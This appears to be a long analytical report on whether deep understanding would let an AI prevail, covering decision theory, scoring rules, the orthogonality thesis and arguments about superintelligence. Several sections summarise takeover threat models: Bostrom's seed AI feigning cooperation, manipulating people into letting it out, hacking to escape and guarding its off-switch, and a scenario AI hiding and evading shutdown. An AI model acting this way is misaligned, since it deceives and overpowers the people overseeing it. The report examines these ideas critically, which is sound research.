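# Would an AI that understands the world deeply win at whatever it pursues?

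## What "systematized winning" means and what the claim assumes

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe include the claim that a superintelligence would reliably get what it aimed at, despite human opposition, because it would understand the world much better than its makers do. A superintelligence is a possible future AI that far exceeds people, and on some definitions large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from understanding the world to reliably succeeding in it combines several separate claims, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about only one of them.

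In this report, "systematized winning" means getting more of what one aims at across many situations, by method rather than luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent writer on AI risk, coined the phrase in 2009 as a definition of rationality for people who wanted to think better.

### Where the slogan came from

The slogan grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of how to choose well) that Yudkowsky discussed in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). A being named Omega, which predicts people's choices, sets two boxes before a player. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega then leaves. Its predictions have been right all 100 times so far.

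The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and whatever they are, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both, and Yudkowsky described this as the dominant view in the field. But if Omega is right with probability p, players who take only the opaque box average p × $1,000,000, while those who take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Players who take both therefore leave with less money on average whenever p is above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, they average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for those who take only the opaque box.

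Yudkowsky quotes a defence of taking both boxes from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were Irene's type, since the predictor gives that type better options, and still maintain that anyone facing the boxes should take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky replied that the predictor rewards only the predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so Rachel is envying a choice she was free to make herself. He thinks no one should stick with a method of reasoning that predictably does worse than an alternative, even his own favourite, Bayesian probability theory.

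He conceded that this was not a decisive argument against causal decision theory. He was objecting more broadly to people who lose repeatedly and console themselves that they reasoned properly. His first wording was "rationalists should win", but some readers took it as a promise that anyone who called themselves a rationalist would succeed without effort. "Systematized winning" was one of the replacements he tried.

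The word "systematized" rules out luck. A comment under *Rationality and Winning*, a later essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a "Lottery Planet" where nearly everyone is miserable and only lottery winners are rich. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and gives one chance in ten million of winning $5 million. Its expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, is a loss of 50 cents. Refusing the ticket is the right choice, even though every rich person on the planet bought one. The slogan is therefore about expected success. But an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can do the best thing by its own estimates and keep losing because the estimates are bad.

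### Does the definition give any guidance?

Several writers in Yudkowsky's own community have complained that "do whatever systematically wins" is not much help to someone who wants to become more rational. *Rationality Is Not Systematized Winning* grants that the slogan fixed a real fault, people's capacity to fool themselves about how they did, but blames it for a loss of focus. It says the community had spent a decade publishing essentially the same essay about why the winning had not happened. It also argues that civilization already supplies working methods for most things people want. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* adds that success in life gives slow and noisy feedback, so a learner can hardly tell whether a technique helped, and that people often succeed by copying their neighbours and working hard.

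*Winning isn't enough* (2024), by Jesse Clifton and a co-author, gives the most thorough version of the objection. It considers four things "winning" could mean. The first is avoiding any plan that is certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. The theorems about such plans show only that an agent who avoids them acts as if it had some set of probabilities and preferences, and a very wide range of beliefs passes that test. The second is doing well in the long run, but the proofs there assume unlimited attempts and no irreversible mistakes. The third is having done well so far. Past success is evidence only if the same causes are still at work, and using past success to show that they are would be circular. The fourth is recommending what already seems right, which gives up on judging acts by their consequences. The paper concludes that people need principles they accept on grounds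 other than winning, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

Yudkowsky's best reply is *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms* (2012), in which he reserves the word "rational" for ways of thinking that systematically make beliefs more accurate or goals easier to reach. Calling it irrational to chase sunk costs, by continuing a project because of money already spent, is informative because it describes a habit that generally keeps people from reaching their goals. The word adds nothing when someone says it is rational to believe that the sky is blue, since they could just say "the sky is blue". Winning is then the test of a method, and the methods that pass it provide the guidance.

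This means the slogan can still serve as a test. But it doesn't answer the point about unlimited attempts, which matters more for AI than for somebody choosing a career. An AI can try out a method for winning board games a million times, but it can't do that with a method for overpowering humanity. A forecast that such a method would work therefore has to be based on an explanation of how it would work, or on success at sufficiently similar tasks.

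### Five links between knowing and winning

Such an account has at least five parts. Suppose the manager of a hardware shop works out in October that her heater supplier will go bankrupt before winter. Her foresight will keep the shelves full only if all of the following are true.

1. Accurate knowledge. Her world model, the internal representation that predicts what will happen next and what would follow from her own actions, has to be right. Prediction here means assigning high probability in advance to what turns out to be true. On the bankruptcy, she does.
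2. A final goal, something she pursues for its own sake and not as a means, which full shelves would serve. If she has resigned and leaves on Friday, she may see the shortage coming and not care.
3. A good plan. She may care a great deal and switch to a second wholesaler, who turns out to buy from the same failing supplier.
4. Action on the plan. She may find a sound wholesaler, fill in the order form and leave it in a drawer until the stock has gone. This is a knowing-doing gap, an agent's failure to act on a correct judgement that it has itself made.
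5. Power over opponents. Head office may not let her place orders of that size, or a rival shop may have seen the same news and bought every heater in the region.

The manager's planning and follow-through are both part of her competence, which is how reliably she achieves a given goal with the actions open to her. Her lack of authority limits her access, which is the set of actions she can carry out given her permissions, tools and physical reach. Power is broader than either and covers all the outcomes an agent can bring about, including against opposition. *Rationality and Winning* makes a similar distinction for people. Someone can hold rational beliefs and make rational choices but still fail through weakness of will or lack of resources, and the essay suggests inheriting a billion dollars as a more reliable way to succeed.

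If each of the five links in this chain had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 59% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide to how much the chain weakens the claim about AI, because the links affect one another. A manager who understands head office well may know whom to ask for an exception, and an agent that fails once may get to try again. Much of the dispute is about whether understanding is strong enough to repair the other links in this way.

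The last link differs from the rest because it involves opponents. Pavel Panchekha accepts that each individual gains by being rational, but he rejects equating rationality with winning. He grants that the argument for equating them is strong in a one-person game. With more players, the result also depends on what the others do, and even two flawless poker players cannot both take the pot.

Writers on AI risk often state the requirement at this link in its most extreme form, as a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this term in 2014 as a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world's future against all opposition. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether an agent has such a lead depends on its situation, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry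 also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't have to show that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, since an AI could wreck civilization and perish with it.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have argued for decades about gaps like the one between the manager's correct forecast and her bad plan. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim there is. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or can't apply it. Teaching him another fact about how to apply the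 maxims would not help, because he would have to apply that fact intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that applying truths is a skill that knowing more truths cannot replace.

His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their replies. People often use a fact without contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, so the endless series need not start. Intellectualists have more trouble with the learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way the learner could swim. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't do it. Many intellectualists answer that the learner must grasp the fact in a practical way. Carlotta Pavese compares this to a computer program, which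 breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute. Critics suspect that such answers rely on know-how under another name.

Neither side thinks that reciting true sentences is enough for skilled performance, and for the claim about AI, this agreement matters more than the quarrel. Anyone who expects deep understanding to bring success must either count know-how as part of understanding, and then give reasons to think the AI would have it, or explain how the AI would acquire it, perhaps through practice. Even know-how doesn't guarantee the access needed to use it. Snowdon (2004), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, objects to treating knowing how as having a practical capacity. The shop manager fits the objection because she knows how to order heaters, but head office won't let her.

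### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" can hide all of these gaps because it sometimes means skill at understanding (learning, explaining, predicting, proving theorems) and sometimes means the ability to achieve goals. For example, someone might argue that AI will be far more intelligent than people, that the more intelligent side wins, and that AI will therefore win.

The argument is persuasive mainly when "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, even against opposition, then the second premise is true by definition, because the side better able to get its way will tend to get its way. No experiment could count against that premise, and we learn nothing about AI from it. The argument then depends entirely on the first premise, which requires evidence for each of the five links. Brilliant results in mathematics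 would support only part of it. If intelligence is instead skill at understanding, the same results support the first premise well, but the second becomes a factual claim that might be false.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly define intelligence by what it does. Part of what it does is steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion, from a rocket to a hamster's muscles. Such a definition is fine, but defining "engine" does not show that a given heap of metal is one. Their companion page *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* gives a better response by dropping the word. An AI that did world-class science thousands of times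 faster than the best scientists would have an enormous impact whatever anyone called it. The argument is then about particular abilities, and one can ask whether an AI would have each of them and what each would achieve.

That question is easy to skip when "intelligence" is used broadly. The description of Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that intelligence covers persuasion, strategy, manipulation and planning as well as abstract reasoning. A superintelligence in that sense has, by definition, much of what the five links require.

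### Which link each position disputes

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the whole chain for a sufficiently capable AI. But they accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so they don't think an AI's knowledge determines its goals. People who deny that understanding determines goals dispute one inference, from what an AI knows to what it wants, and many of them still expect it to win. Others think an AI that truly understood the universe would come to have benign goals. They dispute the orthogonality thesis but need not doubt the AI's power, since an AI that wished people well could win without harming them.

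People in any of these camps can doubt whether an AI would plan and act well. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about aims and power can still ask whether an accurate world model yields good plans, or whether an AI that judges a situation correctly then acts on that judgement. Mathematics bears on the first question, and experiments bear on both.

The remaining position disputes the last link. Its defenders can grant that the AI has accurate knowledge, a goal, a sound plan and the will to carry it out. They deny that these are enough to give it power, because power also depends on authority, trust and resources that other people can withhold.

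## The view that deep understanding would make an AI win

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, and argue that machines can surpass people at both. They then argue that an AI with a large enough lead at both would defeat humanity in a conflict. This second argument owes a lot to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom summarized the argument on the blog of his publisher, Oxford University Press, where he wrote that the plans of a real superintelligence "would very likely work", whereas screenwriters devise the schemes of film AIs to make a satisfying plot.

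Mathematics supports much of the first stage. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which relies on comparisons with animals, computers and chess programs.

### Why good predictors agree

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain prediction by imagining a developer who tries to train an AI to forecast the colour of the sky. The developer has the AI give each colour a number, and rewards it in proportion to the number it gave the colour that appears. The AI soon learns to give every colour an enormous number. The developer then requires the numbers to be probabilities that add up to no more than 100%, but this still doesn't make the forecasts honest.

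Suppose the sky is blue on 80% of days and the AI has no better information about today. It reports a probability q for blue and 1 − q for anything else. If its reward is simply the probability it gave to the true answer, its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which equals 0.2 + 0.6q. That rises steadily with q, so the AI does best by claiming certainty. A claim of 100% earns 0.80 on average, and the honest 80% earns only 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64 for the honest report, a slip that leaves out the 0.04 it earns on days that aren't blue.)

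The remedy is to reward the logarithm of the probability instead. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero.

| Reported chance of blue | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Raising the report from 80% to 99% improves the logarithmic score by 0.21 on blue days but lowers it by 3.00 on other days. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong even once can never make up the loss. Reporting the true chance always gives the best average score.

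Some other scoring rules, such as one based on squared errors, also reward honesty. The logarithmic rule has the further advantage of giving the same total however a question is divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky 80%, and gives dry ground 90% if the sky is blue. The forecaster has then given "blue and dry" 72%. If both happen, the two separate scores, −0.22 and −0.11, add up to −0.33, the same as the score for the combined forecast. Developers train today's language models on this kind of score, applied to predictions of the next word.

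Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that forecasters with the same starting information will agree more and more as they improve, because their predictions are all scored against the same reality. Almost any AI that gets good at predicting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black. This helps engineers, because more data and computing power may well fix an AI's prediction mistakes, and there is little danger that the AI will become excellent at the wrong kind of prediction.

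This reasoning is sound, but it covers only the questions on which the forecasters are scored. A model can forecast webcam frames very well and be useless at predicting how a government would respond to a cyberattack. Deep understanding of the world requires accuracy on questions like the cyberattack one too, where examples are scarcer and the answers arrive late.

### Why good steerers can go different ways

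Steering, unlike prediction, involves a destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite outcomes, so judging how well each one steers requires knowing what each was trying to do. In the book's example, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review* (2025), a car ending up at the supermarket is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if the driver needed a hospital. Much of the skill doesn't depend on the destination, since a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will go.

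Yudkowsky and Soares back this up with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
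- Transitivity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else in the lottery is the same.

Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. The agent's preferences determine these numbers, except for the choice of a zero and a unit. In the supplement, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. We can set Alice's utility at 1 for pepperoni and 0 for pineapple. If she is indifferent between a plain pizza and a gamble with a 70% chance of pepperoni and a 30% chance of pineapple, then plain pizza has a utility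 of 0.7 for her. Bob's utilities are different, but he can also meet all four conditions and be just as good as Alice at getting the pizza he wants.

Agents that violate the conditions can waste resources. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a penny for each swap and end up with the item it started with, three pennies poorer. The supplement gives the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee and the fox refuses, he has either wasted energy by jumping or passed up a good meal.

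Yudkowsky and Soares infer from results like this that an effective mind does two kinds of work, one resembling believing and the other resembling pursuing preferences. Their inference goes a little beyond the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, under stronger conditions.

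Neither theorem restricts what an agent can want, which Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument, but neither guarantees competence. Clifton pointed out that a very wide range of beliefs passes such tests, and a flawless utility function doesn't give a prisoner the means to escape. The theorems also depend on what counts as an outcome. If "grapes before noon" and "grapes after noon" are different outcomes, then even the fox may have consistent preferences, so a footnote in the supplement claims only that no simple utility function that stays the same over time fits him.

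The mathematics separates aims from beliefs but doesn't show that accurate beliefs bring success. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that forming accurate beliefs and pursuing aims overlap in practice, because predicting well sometimes requires planning experiments. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better but still couldn't control the weather.

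Mowshowitz largely agrees with the book, but he thinks that most people, most of the time, steer much less than the definition suggests. They follow habits and let events play out, which he considers the right policy for a mind with limited time and memory. In his account, people get better at something mostly by improving those habits. He thinks an AI with far greater resources would steer deliberately much more of the time. If so, comparing what a person and an AI each know would understate the difference in how they use that knowledge.

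### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Some systems already outperform every person in a narrow domain. The stock market predicts short-term share prices across thousands of companies better than any individual, since anyone who could reliably beat it would get rich by correcting its mistakes. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. But Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with generality, the ability to predict and steer across many domains. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to improve substantially on human performance.

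That last qualification matters because even a superintelligence can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, where either player can force a draw. The definition leaves open whether overpowering humanity is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess, where a more skilled player can win.

Bostrom's main evidence that intelligence brings power is humanity's dominant position, which he credits to some capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and humanity's fate might one day depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Yudkowsky adds an argument about scale, summarized on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Measured by neurons, brain structure or the evolutionary work involved, the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial next to the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee,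 though people tend to think of the two as about equal. An AI that reached the human range might therefore pass through it quickly and keep improving.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objected that much larger increases in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect on power. He asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes a related objection, that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are also cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but this has not given them anything like human dominance.

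Someone who accepts these examples can still hold that power jumps at a threshold that humans crossed and elephants did not. I think that threshold could plausibly be language, writing or planning.

But an AI in conflict with humanity would face opponents who have already crossed that threshold. The human case shows what happens when one species crosses it alone, but it gives no direct evidence of a second jump beyond it.

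Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* question whether general intelligence was the cause of human power. One suggests the cause was humans' ability to store and pass on what they learn. Another notes that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but few of our powers. A third replies that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture was the main cause, a brilliant AI working alone would be less frightening than Bostrom's comparison suggests, though machines can be much better than people at passing on what they learn.

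### The advantages of digital minds

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. AI can take in and produce information faster, and current language models can read several books in seconds. It can also think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once, have a far larger working memory, and move from one computer to another. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies. The copies can share experience directly, and similar enough copies can even share the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers.

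The last two advantages bear on the point about culture. A surgeon needs years to train a successor and still fails to pass on much of what they know. An AI that learned the same skill could pass all of it on to a million copies. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

They also estimate how many copies there might be. Effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has grown by roughly a factor of ten each year. Another ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. They stress that the growth rate is uncertain, and larger models could use up much of the gain.

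An AI could be better than every individual at nearly everything and still be weaker than humanity as a whole, because there are so many people. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard for superintelligence. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's fictional scenario, in which even an AI about as capable as a moderately gifted human genius could outcompete humanity. It could do so because it can copy itself almost at once, while a person takes about 20 years to reach adulthood, and because it can think faster and work without rest.

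Genewein and colleagues mention disadvantages too. Biological brains may use energy more efficiently, and digital systems have to convert signals to interact with the physical world. Shared experience is also limited, because an AI may not learn what its own actions would cause from recordings of what another agent did. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Their forecasts exclude legal constraints and the machinery through which AI would act on the world, and a takeover would depend heavily on both.

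### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's account of how an AI would turn such advantages into control centres on six abilities, which he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes them and their uses:

- Intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to win support and persuade people to let it out of their control.
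- Hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and to escape.
- Technology research, to create weapons, surveillance systems or space transport.
- Economic productivity, to earn money that it can spend on the rest.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with a hacking superpower, for example, would be far better at hacking than all the world's security engineers and intelligence agencies combined. An AI with all six superpowers would have won almost by definition, so the important question is how it could get them.

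He answers that one ability can produce the others. An AI that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills. In his takeover story, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Eventually it does most of that work and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. Then it prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

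How far self-improvement could take an AI depends on what Yudkowsky has called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one much harder, progress may slow well before the AI exceeds the rest of civilization. The 2025 book relies less on self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, rapid self-improvement in its scenario comes only after humans have lost control, so the AI has to win through its advantages in numbers, speed and coordination.

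Bostrom also argues that a "wise singleton", a patient and internally coordinated agent with no opponents, could colonize much of the accessible universe with fairly modest abilities, and that human intelligence would already be enough. Humanity falls short because it is neither united nor especially patient. This argument makes intelligence seem less like the limiting factor than Bostrom's gorilla comparison does, and it does not settle how much intelligence an AI would need if billions of people were trying to stop it.

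### From the chessboard to the world

Most versions of the argument end with the step from superior ability to victory. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this step as the claim that a superintelligence would far surpass people in planning, speed, memory, persuasion and much else, and so could probably anticipate and counter any attempt to control it. A reconstruction of Bostrom's case from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has a more demanding premise, that the AI has both the cognitive and the physical means to bring all the earth's resources under its control. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

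Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite illustration is chess. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human champion, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. They call the result an "easy call" and the moves a "hard call", and they think the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is also an easy call.

The chess half of this argument is beyond dispute. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. If the two ratings are comparable, the standard formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(706/400)), or about 1.7 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

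Lee objects that the world is not much like a chessboard. As a student he helped to write a program that listed every four-move sequence, scored the final positions and worked backwards to find the best move. This was possible because the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does. They give a chess program a perfect world model, whereas an AI in the open world has to learn its model and will often find that it is wrong. Lee points to Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good filament for the light bulb.

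A reader commented on the essay that Lee overstates the contrast. Chess has too many possible games for any computer to search them all, so programs rely on rules of thumb. AI has also beaten nearly all human players at StarCraft, a game in which each side hides much of what it is doing. This is a good reply to the claim that AI needs complete information, but StarCraft still has fixed rules, and developers can have an AI practise it as often as they like.

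Bostrom gave Lee another answer in an interview, saying that a more intelligent designer can avoid much trial and error by choosing designs that work even if some measurements are off, much as Lego bricks click into place without any measuring. Where such a design exists, the AI needs less knowledge than Lee supposes. This answer applies better to molecules than to human opponents, because opponents can change their behaviour on purpose.

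Lee also expected AI to plateau near human level on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. That has not happened in mathematics and computer science. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that go beyond what people already knew, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. These results remove one reason for doubting that AI can greatly exceed people, but we can't infer from them how an AI would fare against people who could interfere with it.

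Chess also forbids most forms of interference. The supplement notes that Stockfish's opponent can't escape checkmate "short of turning Stockfish off", but outside chess, people could try to turn an AI off. Bostrom argues on the Oxford University Press blog that a superintelligence would foresee this and take precautions. He asks whether the other great apes would have a much better chance if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck. They presumably wouldn't, because people would guard their necks. But people could start doing so immediately, while an AI might have to get hold of other computers before it could protect itself.

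The starting position matters as well. Chess players start with equal forces, which lets skill decide the game. If Stockfish has only a king and its opponent has a king and queen, a competent club player will win however well Stockfish plays. The chess result therefore applies to the world only if an AI would start with enough access, and could predict the effects of its actions well enough, for its greater skill to decide the outcome.

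Yudkowsky and Soares think the internet provides that access. An AI could use it to pay people, blackmail them or break into the systems that run infrastructure, and later to control robots. AI Frontiers repeats their example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that people will give an AI money, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could spend the money on something its donors and operators were trying to prevent.

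They also stress that the AI would need only one plan to work. In their scenario, an AI called Sable tries many tactics. If an AI had 20 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. But plans can share a requirement. If all 20 depend on nobody shutting the AI down early, and there is a 30% chance that nobody does, then adding more plans can't raise the overall chance of success above 30%.

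Mowshowitz identifies three "hard steps" in the Sable story that work like shared requirements. The copies of the AI have to cooperate, the AI has to get well ahead of other AIs, and people have to fail to coordinate a response. He doesn't think the third step is very hard. He expects that many people would suspect something was wrong but that this would change little, and he recalls how long countries kept adding lead to petrol despite clear warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares can add that hiding, coordinating copies and dividing opponents are themselves steering problems, so a more capable AI should be better at all three. This is their best answer to the chess objection, but it works only to the extent that skill at steering can get an AI the access it lacks at the start.

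## The view that understanding does not supply aims

Skill at achieving aims is dangerous only in a system that has aims. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that knowledge can't supply them, because beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If two people read the same forecast of heavy rain, one might pack an umbrella while the other, a farmer whose wheat is dying, puts the irrigation pump away. They believe the same thing about the weather but act differently because they want different things. Someone who didn't care about anything would read the forecast and do nothing. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation. It holds that every action needs a desire as well as a belief.

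Defenders of this view often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by asking what should change when mind and world disagree. If a woman believes her fridge is full and finds it empty, she should change the belief, but if she wants it to be full, she goes shopping. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theory from neuroscience in which both beliefs and goals are represented as probability distributions. In his example, a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, so the creature finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. A forecaster could use the same distribution as a prediction, and would revise it in response to the cold. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether they represent a belief or a desire.

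Critics of Hume reply that some beliefs motivate on their own. A man who judges that he ought to pull a stranger out of a river seems to need no further desire before he jumps in. Humeans answer that he already wanted to do what was right, and they point to people who make the same judgement but stay on the bank. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the argument about AI does not depend on Hume's full theory.

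### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. Armstrong (2013) points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis resembles Hume's view but covers less. Hume wrote about reason and morality, and "reason" might include an ability to recognize what is right. The thesis concerns only final goals and intelligence, and by "intelligence" Armstrong means efficiency at reaching goals with limited knowledge and resources.

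Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that moral facts exist and motivate every fully rational being. An AI might still lack whatever faculty responds to those facts and yet be superb at choosing means to its ends. A philosopher could call such an AI irrational, but it would be no less effective.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose main aim was to become less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He excludes goals like these and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

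Armstrong's first argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designer chooses. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with some goal G, designing the best ordinary machine for pursuing G. If the agent could succeed, a real machine could have that goal. Anyone who denies this must hold that even a human society with a million years, vast resources and strong motivation would fail to design an efficient machine with goal G.

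He then considers AIs of about human ability. Human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and the things people do as means to an end vary even more. A man held at gunpoint will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, with no change in his intelligence. A programmer could build the same kind of threat into an AI, using one simple component to measure progress towards a goal and punish the rest of the system for falling short.

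Armstrong's argument about superintelligence relies mainly on an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. If people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to and choose the one that served G best. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. Someone who rejects the thesis would therefore have to say that nobody could ever build an Oracle.

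The human-level AI could ask the Oracle which plans are worth considering, since that is also a question about the world, so it is probably not a serious gap that the AI might never think to ask about the winning plan. A bigger limitation is that the thesis is about which agents can exist. Armstrong says his evidence doesn't prove it for the agents people could actually build. He only warns designers that intelligence will not guarantee good goals, and doesn't estimate how likely bad goals are.

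### Any goal, or no goal at all

Writers on AI draw two conclusions from the separation of knowledge and aims. One is that a very knowledgeable AI may have any goal, including one disastrous for people. The other is that it may have no goal at all.

The orthogonality thesis supports only the conclusion that any goal is possible. Armstrong assumes that an AI has goals, so a system that wanted nothing would not count as intelligent in his sense. It could still be highly intelligent in the other sense, which is skill at understanding. Hume's theory allows for such a system, because if belief and desire are separate, one could exist without the other. LawZero, a non-profit research organization in Montreal, has adopted as a design principle the view that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds.

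If every capable AI must have goals, developers have to give it the right ones, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If a capable AI can lack goals, developers could leave them out. But the Oracle argument also shows that this gives little protection by itself, since anyone with a goal could connect an agent to the system and use its knowledge.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed plan for an AI without goals comes from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award who later founded LawZero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

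- Affordances are the actions open to a system, roughly what this report calls access. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still be unable to act on the world.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world to pose the dangers it describes. Removing any one of these should therefore prevent most ways of losing control, but the paper proposes restricting both goals and actions in case one restriction fails. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals, and its only actions would be to output probabilities.

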